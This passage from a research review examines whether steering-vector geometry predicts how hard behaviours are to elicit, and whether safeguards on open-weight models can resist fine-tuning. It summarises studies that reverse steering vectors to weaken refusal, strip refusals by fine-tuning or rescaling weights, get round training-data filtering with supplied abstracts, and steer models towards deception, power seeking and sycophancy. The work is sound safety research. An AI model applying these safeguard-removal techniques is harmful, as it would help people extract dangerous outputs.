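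| Signal-to-noise ratio (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Model reads contrasting examples | Strength of effect and, less well, which layers respond | Correlation of 0.76 | Indirect |
| Directional agreement and separability (Braun and colleagues) | Model reads contrasting examples | Strength and reliability of effect at one layer | Both linked to larger effects and fewer backfires across 36 behaviours | Indirect |
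| Output-matrix readout (Billa) | Model reads prompts with one-token answers | Strength of effect and best layer | Correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 on matched concepts, 0.18 on mixed ones | Indirect; replaces a sweep over layers |
| Early steered activations (Fan and colleagues) | Steering vector and the first six steered tokens at each strength | Whether a given strength will work | Macro-F1 of about 0.7 on new concepts | Direct evidence of a shorter search, but no forecast of its length |

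## The view that cheap predictors will not carry over to new models and behaviours

The argument that low-compute predictors of search effort will fail comes from several literatures rather than a single school of researchers: statistics, the study of curvature in neural networks, work on how training changes a model, and tests of steering in new settings. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who think prediction works, because they report where their own methods failed.

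The objections are easier to weigh if we separate two kinds of forecast. A ranking predicts which behaviours will take longer to elicit than others, while an absolute forecast predicts how many trials a behaviour will take. A ranking is enough to choose which behaviours to test first, but evaluators need an absolute forecast to decide whether a behaviour is too easy to elicit.

### How uncertain a correlation of 0.37 is

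The only direct evidence that activation geometry predicts the number of trials is the Spearman correlation of 0.37 that Robertson and colleagues found between granularity and T95. Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ observations. It converts $r$ to a quantity $z$ whose error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

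For $r = 0.37$, $z$ is 0.388. With 60 combinations of trait and model, the standard error is 0.132, so the 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from 0.129 to 0.648. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.57.

This assumes that the 60 combinations are independent, but they are 20 traits measured on three models. "Humorous" has the same definition on Gemma and Llama, and may be hard to steer in both for the same reason. If we count the 20 traits as the sample instead, the standard error rises to 0.243 and the interval becomes −0.09 to 0.70, which includes zero.

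The right answer is probably between the two. Suppose that granularity correlates at 0.75 between models, which is in line with what Robertson and colleagues found for a related measure, and that T95 correlates at 0.4, which is a guess. The 60 combinations then carry about as much information as 60 / (1 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.4) = 37.5 independent ones, and the interval for the correlation between granularity and T95 is 0.05 to 0.62. Estimating that correlation to within 0.1 either way would take about 290 independent traits.

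Even a correlation of exactly 0.37 gives only a weak ranking. If the data are roughly normal, the trait with higher granularity takes longer in about 63 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Granularity is worse at predicting the actual number of trials. Even the more favourable Pearson correlation of 0.44 reduces the typical error by only 10 per cent. The published spread is 10.7 trials, so an evaluator using granularity would still typically be wrong by almost ten trials, in searches that average about 14.

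The best reply is that other correlations also have intervals that exclude zero. The correlation of −0.46 between granularity and best score, from only 20 observations, has an interval of −0.75 to −0.02, which just excludes zero. Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of 0.72 between their signal-to-noise ratio and steerability after controlling for layer. Even if only their 38 datasets count as observations, the interval is 0.52 to 0.85. This is good evidence that the ratio can rank behaviours by how strongly they respond to steering. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't measure the number of trials, and Bas and Novak found no link between separation and steering success.

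### What the later layers do to a steering vector

Agreement, granularity and the signal-to-noise ratio don't measure how the later layers respond to the added vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured part of that response in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*.

They begin with a behavioural loss, $L(v) = -\log p(y)$, averaged over a set of prompts. Here $v$ is the steering vector and $p(y)$ is the probability that the steered model begins its answer with a token $y$ typical of the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the vector:

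$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_i\,\partial v_j}$$

First derivatives give the slope of the loss as the vector changes, and second derivatives give the curvature, or how fast that slope changes. Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along it. A step of length $s$ in that direction adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$ to the loss, on top of the effect of the slope. A step of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1. Azizi and colleagues call high-curvature directions sharp and low-curvature ones flat.

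The experiments used one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, all with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model was steered on four behaviours (positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful answers and refusal) at three layers, giving 36 conditions. In every condition the largest curvature was at least 50 times the smallest.

They then built a vector from only the part of the ordinary steering vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. With this vector, the model favoured a token for the opposite behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of prompts across the 36 conditions. This result is less striking because random directions had rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were above that range.

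Removing the sharp part gives stronger evidence. This part accounts for only 1 to 5 per cent of the ordinary vector's squared length. If it accounts for 4 per cent, for example, the cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Yet the cleaned vectors did better than the ordinary ones in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote full answers. At one layer of Qwen, steering towards refusal with the ordinary vector lowered the refusal rate from 78 to 44 per cent, while the cleaned vector raised it to 98 per cent.

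This is a serious problem for predictors that use only contrasting examples. The two vectors are almost identical, so a statistic that compares the examples with the steering vector would give nearly the same value for both, even though one works and the other backfires. The variance of the activations doesn't seem to reveal the sharp directions either. Azizi and colleagues compared the directions of highest variance with the sharpest directions in only one condition, and the two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would.

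An attacker can use the same correction. When Azizi and colleagues reversed the vectors to weaken refusal, Qwen failed to refuse 80 per cent of harmful requests with the cleaned vector and 68 per cent with the ordinary one. On Llama, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent. A forecast based on searches with ordinary vectors could therefore overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

But the ordinary vectors may have been unusually poor. Azizi and colleagues built each one from 20 pairs of examples, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 samples vary widely. Azizi and colleagues also tried the refusal direction discovered by Arditi and colleagues, and it produced refusals every time without correction.

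Curvature could itself become a predictor, since estimating it takes about 40 seconds per layer, or roughly 21 minutes for a 32-layer model. Billa tested an even simpler measurement, which nudges an activation in ten random directions and records how far the output moves. Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, greater sensitivity went with weaker steering, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 for five families of concepts. (Steering these concepts also works better in later layers, so part of the correlation may just reflect depth.)

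Azizi and colleagues suggest judging a vector's quality by the sharp share of its squared length. In each model, the better of the two refusal vectors they compared had the smaller sharp share, at 0.44 per cent against 0.98 on Qwen and 1.30 per cent against 2.61 on Llama. But the better vector on Llama had a larger sharp share than the worse one on Qwen, so no single cutoff would work for both models. The measurement might help to rank vectors within a model, but nobody has tested whether it predicts the number of trials.

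### Directions that move during training

A measurement might also be accurate for one version of a model and wrong for the next. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) studied this in models' weights rather than their activations. They also proved a theorem about random search that helps explain why absolute forecasts are difficult.

The theorem concerns small random changes to a model's weights. Suppose that a change $\delta$ improves the score on some task by approximately $a \cdot \delta$, where $a$ is the direction of fastest improvement. Someone draws $N$ changes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, and keeps the best. The expected improvement is then approximately

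$$\sigma\,\|a\|\,\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. In a larger model, a random change is closer to perpendicular to $a$, but it is also longer, and the two effects cancel. Random search can therefore find useful changes even in a model with billions of weights.

A single local measurement, the slope $\|a\|$, determines how improvement depends on budget, which is partly encouraging for forecasters. But they would need to estimate it precisely. Suppose an attacker needs an improvement of $2\sigma\|a\|$. If the estimate is right, a random draw achieves this 2.3 per cent of the time, so the search takes 44 draws on average. If the true slope is 20 per cent smaller than the estimate, the same improvement is 2.5 standard deviations away and takes 161 draws, nearly four times as many. Ranking behaviours requires much less precision, because a behaviour with a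 steeper slope still takes fewer draws to reach the same improvement.

The theorem also requires the score to respond almost linearly to changes. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this held for changes with a standard deviation of around 0.0001, while larger ones mostly did damage. On one set of science questions, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found no size of change at which random search worked. They expect the theory to apply to steering directions too, but steering strong enough to visibly change a model's behaviour may be outside the linear range.

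In their experiments on changing structure, they trained a small transformer on four tasks with digits, then on one task until it forgot others, and then briefly on all four again. At each stage, they found the small set of directions in which the weights most needed to change for a given task. After 100 steps of retraining, the overlap between this set and the original had fallen from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17.

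They repeated the experiment with small trainable add-ons to two pretrained language models. The directions measured just before retraining captured about 15 per cent of the change that restored the lost skill. The first ten steps of retraining captured about 77 per cent, but measuring those steps requires starting to retrain.

This evidence applies only indirectly to a released model, because its weights stay fixed unless someone changes them, and an evaluator can measure the exact version the developer plans to release. The clearest results also come from very small models. On a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the apparent low-dimensional structure was indistinguishable from sampling noise.

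The ranking of behaviours also appears fairly stable across models. Braun describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that steerability correlated strongly between a Llama and a Qwen chat model, which suggests that it depends largely on the behaviour or the dataset. The objection is more serious when a developer makes an absolute forecast before the last round of training, or applies one to a version that someone else has trained further. The developer could solve the first problem by repeating the measurements after training, but can't measure every later version.

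### Measuring the procedure instead of the behaviour

A behaviour can look hard to elicit because the evaluator built the steering vector badly. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied the text from which they collected activations and the tokens they used, and kept the rest of the method the same. Four of their six combinations show how much this matters:

| Text the model reads | Activations used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average success |
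|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt and answer | Average of all tokens | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

For each vector, Ye and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and kept the best result, so the differences don't come from a poor choice of layer or strength. They explain the differences by saying that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, and that text already containing it is a poorer source.

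The choice of source affects rankings as well as absolute scores. With the last token of the prompt and answer, Gemma looks about eight times as easy to steer as Llama. With the last token of the prompt alone, the ratio is less than two. Researchers also disagree about which source is best. Robertson and colleagues found that vectors averaged over the answer steered better than those from the end of the prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues got their best average result in this comparison from the end of the prompt. (Their averages also included the tokens of the prompt, so the two comparisons aren't quite the same.)

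Changing the grader causes a similar problem, mostly for absolute forecasts. Azizi and colleagues first counted refusals on Mistral by searching for set phrases, which gave a refusal rate of 12 per cent without steering. When a language model graded the same answers, the rate was 52 per cent, already above a threshold of 50 per cent. The cleaned vector increased refusals under both graders. In the experiments by Robertson and colleagues, three graders ranked the 20 traits by difficulty fairly similarly, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.93, but all three chose the same best setting for only nine traits.

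The search method also matters, as it does in optimisation generally. Robertson and colleagues measured T95 with one optimiser and don't report whether granularity predicts it for another. Even with the method held fixed, one of their diagnostics did not carry over to other models. On Gemma 3 27B, the variation in length among the activation differences predicted how much a trait would benefit from rescaling them (a correlation of 0.65), but it did not predict this on the other two models.

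Evaluators can deal with much of this by fixing the examples, the grader and the optimiser in advance and publishing them. Forecasts from different evaluators would then be comparable, and a ranking might stay much the same under small changes. But attackers don't have to follow the evaluator's procedure, so an absolute forecast would apply only to those who do.

### A forecast that failed on the next model

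*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a predictor works on a new model. Developers usually tune steering in ordinary chat, but many people use models as agents, which call tools over several steps. Pinto measured the steering coefficient that produced half of the full effect in each setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 21 per cent larger for the agent than in chat, but on most of the other models it was smaller for the agent.

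Pinto then built a predictor of this shift from measurements that require no steered answers. Its predictions had a perfect rank correlation with the results on four model families, and again on five. Before testing Gemma 3 12B, Pinto publicly registered a prediction that it would need a larger coefficient as an agent than in chat, with the largest relative increase of all. It needed only 62 per cent of the chat coefficient, so both the predicted direction and the predicted ranking were wrong.

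A perfect ranking of four models is weak evidence that a feature is predictive, because a useless feature has a one in 24 chance of producing it. A researcher who tries two dozen unrelated features should expect about one to rank all four correctly. With five models, each feature's chance falls to one in 120.

An attempt to put coefficients on a common scale also failed with the new model, Gemma. Pinto divided each chat coefficient by the typical length of the model's activations. For the first five combinations of model and task, the rescaled values differed by a factor of at most 2.7, which suggested that an evaluator could compare them across models. Adding Gemma raised that factor to almost 22.

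Pinto's test is limited evidence about search effort because it involved only one new model and the task was to predict a change between two settings, not a number of trials. Billa's output-matrix readout did far worse at this task than guessing the average, but as Pinto points out, Billa never claimed that it could predict such a change.

Evidence from other work is mixed. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that three other methods of controlling models were "extremely brittle across models and tasks". *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the overall pattern of side effects was similar across three models, but the behaviours at its centre differed. Landscape features in optimisation have also often failed on new kinds of problem.

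The best reply to this view is that Billa's measurements on one model ranked concepts well by steering strength on other models. This is good evidence that a ranking of familiar concepts will carry over to a new model, but much weaker evidence that the measure will work for a new kind of behaviour, since it did poorly on concepts in mixed formats.

To test predictions of search effort itself, an evaluator could measure granularity for 20 new behaviours on a model such as Gemma 3 27B, publish the predicted number of trials for each, and then run three 50-trial searches per behaviour. The 60 searches would take about 225 hours on one rented processor and cost about $600.

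## The view that safeguards on open weights should be assumed removable

Some researchers dispute a premise of the forecasting debate, that the effort of an attack matters. They think it matters little because a determined user can undo any safeguard that developers currently know how to train into a model. They therefore think an evaluator should remove the safeguard first and then measure what the model can do without it.

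Casper and colleagues make this argument mainly about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best ones last for only several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights). Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands of steps would be a meaningful barrier, because they estimate that such an attack would cost tens of dollars.

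Some safeguards can still be harder to remove than others, but it is unclear whether any are hard enough to stop the people a developer is worried about. The answer may differ between a model trained to withhold harmful information and one that never learned it.

### What refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability a model's refusals conceal. An ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to the model with and without its safeguards, then compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They used the product of two easier measurements instead:

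$$E = c \times a$$

Here $c$ is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, and $a$ is its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related subjects. The safety gap is the difference in $E$ between the stripped model and the released one.

They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by light fine-tuning and, in all but the largest model, also by editing refusal out of the weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95 per cent. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which on the biology questions stayed at about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama and 85 per cent for the largest.

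If compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent at both sizes, $E$ rises from 0.03 to 0.52 in the smallest Llama and from 0.04 to 0.81 in the largest. An evaluator who tested only the released versions would rate the two models about equally safe, although the same increase in compliance raises $E$ much more in the larger one.

The measure is crude. A completely ignorant model that always complied would score 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. A model might also do worse on real dangerous questions than on harmless ones about the same subject. Fine-tuning typically lowered scores on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though editing refusal out of the weights did little damage. The models had only ordinary safety training, so these results don't show whether a defence built to resist tampering would hold.

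### Removing the safeguard without breaking the model

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did test such defences. They ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations using Optuna, the search library that Robertson and colleagues used for steering, for a total of 7,560 trials. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

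A configuration counted only if the tampered model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by at most a tenth. This rule guards against counting models that comply with harmful requests but are incompetent. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule and maximised harmfulness alone, one form of fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy on that test from 59 to 18 per cent.

Even under the rule, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.93, so size seems to offer no protection. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a company can weaken them by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

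The defences mostly failed. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18 per cent on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with little training and mostly harmless data. Booster, a defence they tuned against that attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82. Booster therefore raised the effort an attack needs, but only from very little to an ordinary amount.

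The narrow range from 0.86 to 0.90 leaves forecasters little difference between models to predict. But these are the best scores from 40 trials, and two models could both reach 0.88, one on the second trial and the other on the thirty-eighth. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a model's average score across malicious attacks reflects how much searching an attacker might need, but this is an average of best scores and doesn't count trials. The trial-by-trial records of the searches would show how many trials it took to reach a given score on each model.

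### Too many attacks to test

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that testing every tampering attack is "computationally prohibitive". Even a standard fine-tuning attack requires choosing a training algorithm, a learning rate (which sets the size of each step), a number of steps and a dataset. Five options for each give 625 combinations for one attack on one model. Users can also prune a model, merge it with another, compress it or alter its activations. A defence that withstands one kind of tampering can fail against another, and nobody yet knows which tests are necessary.

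Forecasts would be most useful here. If evaluators can run only a small fraction of the possible tests, a forecast of which attacks are most likely to work would help them choose which tests to run. It would not replace testing, so it could be useful even if it only ranked attacks roughly. However, the predictors described so far come from steering experiments, so researchers would first have to show that these predictors can also rank fine-tuning attacks.

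One successful attack is enough to show that a user can remove a safeguard, so evaluators don't always need an exhaustive search. Because the first few attacks on ordinary refusal training usually succeed, a forecast would save evaluators very little work. A forecast would be more valuable for a defence that survives the standard attacks, but there are few such defences to base it on.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

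When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker far more capable than someone with tens of dollars to spend. This attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They reduced refusals to near zero, then tried to make the model as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

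The altered version of gpt-oss had mixed results in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, since on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious training. They didn't give the rival models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

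Removing refusals did not change the results of the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them. Further training barely improved the results. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The main obstacles were general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early.

In their one forecast of search effort, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. They point out that this many attempts may be feasible for someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

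OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. METR (2025), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

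The result is still not a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues note that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model more. They also warn against judging releases only by the risk each one adds, since small increases could eventually add up to a dangerous level.

### Which developers report tampering tests

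Casper and colleagues surveyed frontier open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, with published results from pre-release adversarial fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues found little reporting by other developers in 2025. Meta said it had evaluated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported that Qwen 2.5 rarely complied with requests about topics such as crime and fraud, but the company apparently had not tried to remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

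Both surveys predate the large open-weight releases of late 2026, so they don't show whether Mistral tested Large 4 for tampering or Amazon tested Ergo. Mistral made Large 4 available as a preview on 6 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the weights followed on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. An evaluator who tested the preview would have had to repeat the work on the final version.

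The newer models are also much stronger than gpt-oss, so OpenAI's reassuring results don't carry over to them. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and reports that it beat two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on software tasks kept out of its training data. Amazon says one reason to publish the weights is that users can customise Ergo with their own data, but this also lets them fine-tune away its safeguards.

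### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

All this is good evidence that users can remove refusal from current models with little effort. It is weaker evidence about models that lack dangerous knowledge, because an attacker who removes refusal from such a model still has to teach it the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an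 unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

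This shows that developers can change the cost of an attack, but the cost is still small. Each of the largest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or about $136 at an assumed four dollars per processor-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's test could spend thousands of times as much, and nobody knows whether the filtered models would resist an attack on that budget.

There was also a simpler way round the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Another defence, which disrupts the activations associated with harmful topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. (An attacker who already has the right text may gain little from the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.)

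How well filtering works also seems to depend on what it removes and how thoroughly. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and which OpenAI trained without the halving. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but doesn't lastingly change simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. The best evidence that developers can make tampering harder is therefore about capabilities, while steering forecasts are mainly about dispositions.

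### Identical models that take different amounts of retraining

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that even this resistance was an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model. Suppose that a model multiplies two weights, both equal to 1, and uses only their product. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the product at 1, so the model gives exactly the same outputs. But fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and here the effect of each weight depends on the size of the other. For small steps, the product now moves

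$$\frac{10^2 + 0.1^2}{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 50$$

times as far per step. An attacker can rescale some of the weights in a real model in a similar way, with almost no computing.

Rosati and colleagues did this to the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on questions about biology. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
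|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage completely. It could also make the unfiltered model look tamper-resistant. The unfiltered model normally took a median of 125 steps to reach 60 per cent accuracy on those questions, but 225 after the slower rescaling, compared with 150 for the filtered model.

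The results for new questions support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6, though three runs are too few to measure the remaining gap precisely. The table also compares a filtered model that Rosati and colleagues had sped up with an unfiltered one that they hadn't, whereas a real attacker would use the fastest available version of each. The attack ran for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, so the experiment doesn't show how the longer attack would have gone.

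It does show that how much training O'Brien and colleagues' attacks needed depended partly on the arbitrary scale of the weights. In another of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, rescaling the weights was exactly equivalent to changing the learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate in their attacks, so trying several might have produced a faster attack even without rescaling.

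Rosati and colleagues also prove that limiting how much information a model retains cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. Their counterexample is a tiny artificial model that contains no information about the correct answers when released, yet learns all of them in one step. They accept that filtering can still be useful, but think a guarantee would also need to limit how fast an attacker can retrain the model.

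The same point applies to forecasts of fine-tuning effort from activations. This rescaling leaves the activations passed between layers unchanged, so directional agreement, granularity and the signal-to-noise ratio would be the same before and after. They therefore couldn't be used to predict which version takes more steps to fine-tune. Forecasts of steering effort don't have this problem, because steering would work equally well on both versions.

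### Deleting a skill after training

Filtering requires a developer to know what to leave out before an expensive training run. Deleting a dangerous skill after an evaluation finds it would be more convenient. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, November 2026) reports tests of existing deletion methods at the AI company Reflection. Proud and Fram accept that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model, so the aim is to make recovery as expensive as possible.

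Researchers looked for a method that would remove a chosen skill, resist attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous skills, such as recalling facts about geography and film directors and writing Perl programs, in models with 67 million to eight billion parameters. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

Some facts were merely hidden. Two models that Proud and Fram had trained to conceal geographical facts refused all 159 direct questions. A weaker model then supplied possible answers, and the concealing models judged each one by yes or no. When the right answer was on the list, they picked it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the original model. (Over all 159 facts, including those where the list lacked the right answer, they did no better than the weaker model's own most frequent answer.)

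When Proud and Fram tried to remove the ability to program in Perl by editing every layer at once, the share of Perl problems that one model solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent in six training steps, which made it hard to stop before damaging other skills. When they edited only one layer, they could stop in all five runs without exceeding their limits on damage to Python, Bash and general text. But all five models regained at least half of the lost performance after training on only eight examples.

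Strengthening refusal itself also gave uneven protection. Proud and Fram trained models to resist the removal of refusal directions, and these models still refused 89 to 100 per cent of the time under that attack, while the refusal rate of models with ordinary refusal training fell to zero. Fine-tuning removed refusal from both kinds of model at the smallest budget tested.

The measured difficulty of restoring a skill can depend on how the weights are stored. Training usually keeps them at high precision, but developers often release and run models in a less precise 16-bit format. In that format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so an attacker who changes a weight from 1 to 1.003 loses the change when saving the model. Rounding erased about 82 per cent of the skill recovered by the gentlest attacks on the Perl edits. Stronger attacks kept almost all of it, so rounding is no defence.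 But an evaluator who tests only gentle attacks in the released format could greatly overestimate how hard a skill is to restore.

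## Whether dangerous dispositions follow the pattern of harmless traits

Most of the evidence that activation geometry predicts how well steering works comes from harmless traits, such as formality or nautical talk. To forecast how easily someone could elicit deception or power seeking, an evaluator has to assume that dangerous dispositions respond to steering similarly. This assumption may be wrong, because developers train models against deception but not against nautical talk. Safety training could make a disposition harder to elicit than its geometry would predict. It could also merely suppress the disposition, and steering might then bring it out easily.

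### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at one fixed layer. These included personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and points of style such as double spacing. Another group, which they call misalignment behaviours, included deception, manipulation and power seeking. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers.

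They describe deception, power seeking and hallucination as among the most steerable behaviours, and find this alarming. Steerability here means improvement over prompting, in which the researcher simply instructs the model to play the part. On hallucination, steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting. The averages for whole groups are less dramatic:

| Group | Steering | Prompting the same model |
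|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Misalignment behaviours gained only 1.9 points on average, so large gains on a few must have been offset by losses on others, such as psychopathy. A gain can also be large because the model responds poorly to the instruction, perhaps because of its safety training. An attacker cares more about the score steering reaches than about how far it beats prompting.

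In another of their experiments, misalignment behaviours and personality traits peaked at lower scores than stock characters and points of style as the coefficient rose, and declined sooner. This seems to conflict with the table, where personality traits score highest, so the ranking seems to depend on how they averaged the results. If misalignment behaviours do decline sooner, fewer coefficients will work, and a search for one that works should take longer.

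### Harmful traits with similar granularity

Robertson and colleagues' published results allow a more direct comparison for their three safety-related traits, "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating". If granularity affects harmful and harmless traits in the same way, these three should reach about the same best scores as harmless traits of similar granularity. Each cell below gives the trait's best score, followed by the average best score of the four harmless traits nearest to it in the granularity ranking, two on each side where possible.

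| Trait | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 55.3 / 72.5 | 79.8 / 83.8 | 59.9 / 73.8 |
| Sycophantic | 64.0 / 70.6 | 84.8 / 90.3 | 67.6 / 83.5 |
| Hallucinating | 72.7 / 83.8 | 91.3 / 86.9 | 84.6 / 85.3 |

"Evil" and "sycophantic" scored 4 to 17 points lower than their harmless neighbours on all three models, while "hallucinating" showed no consistent pattern. A forecast based on harmless traits would have overestimated how easy evil and sycophancy were to elicit. Overestimating is the safer mistake for an evaluator, but three traits are far too few to rely on forecasts erring in that direction. Some harmless traits, such as "self-deprecating", also score lower than their granularity would predict.

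*PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality traits. Steering raised carelessness by 81.0 points and nervousness by 32.6, but safety training largely prevented steering from bringing out directly harmful traits.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits. The largest gains were mostly for exaggerated or undesirable styles. In Qwen, the top five included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, barely changed, but they scored highly without steering and so had little room to rise. The size of a gain depends on the starting score as well as on how well steering works, so the larger gains for undesirable styles don't necessarily mean that models are easier to steer towards them.

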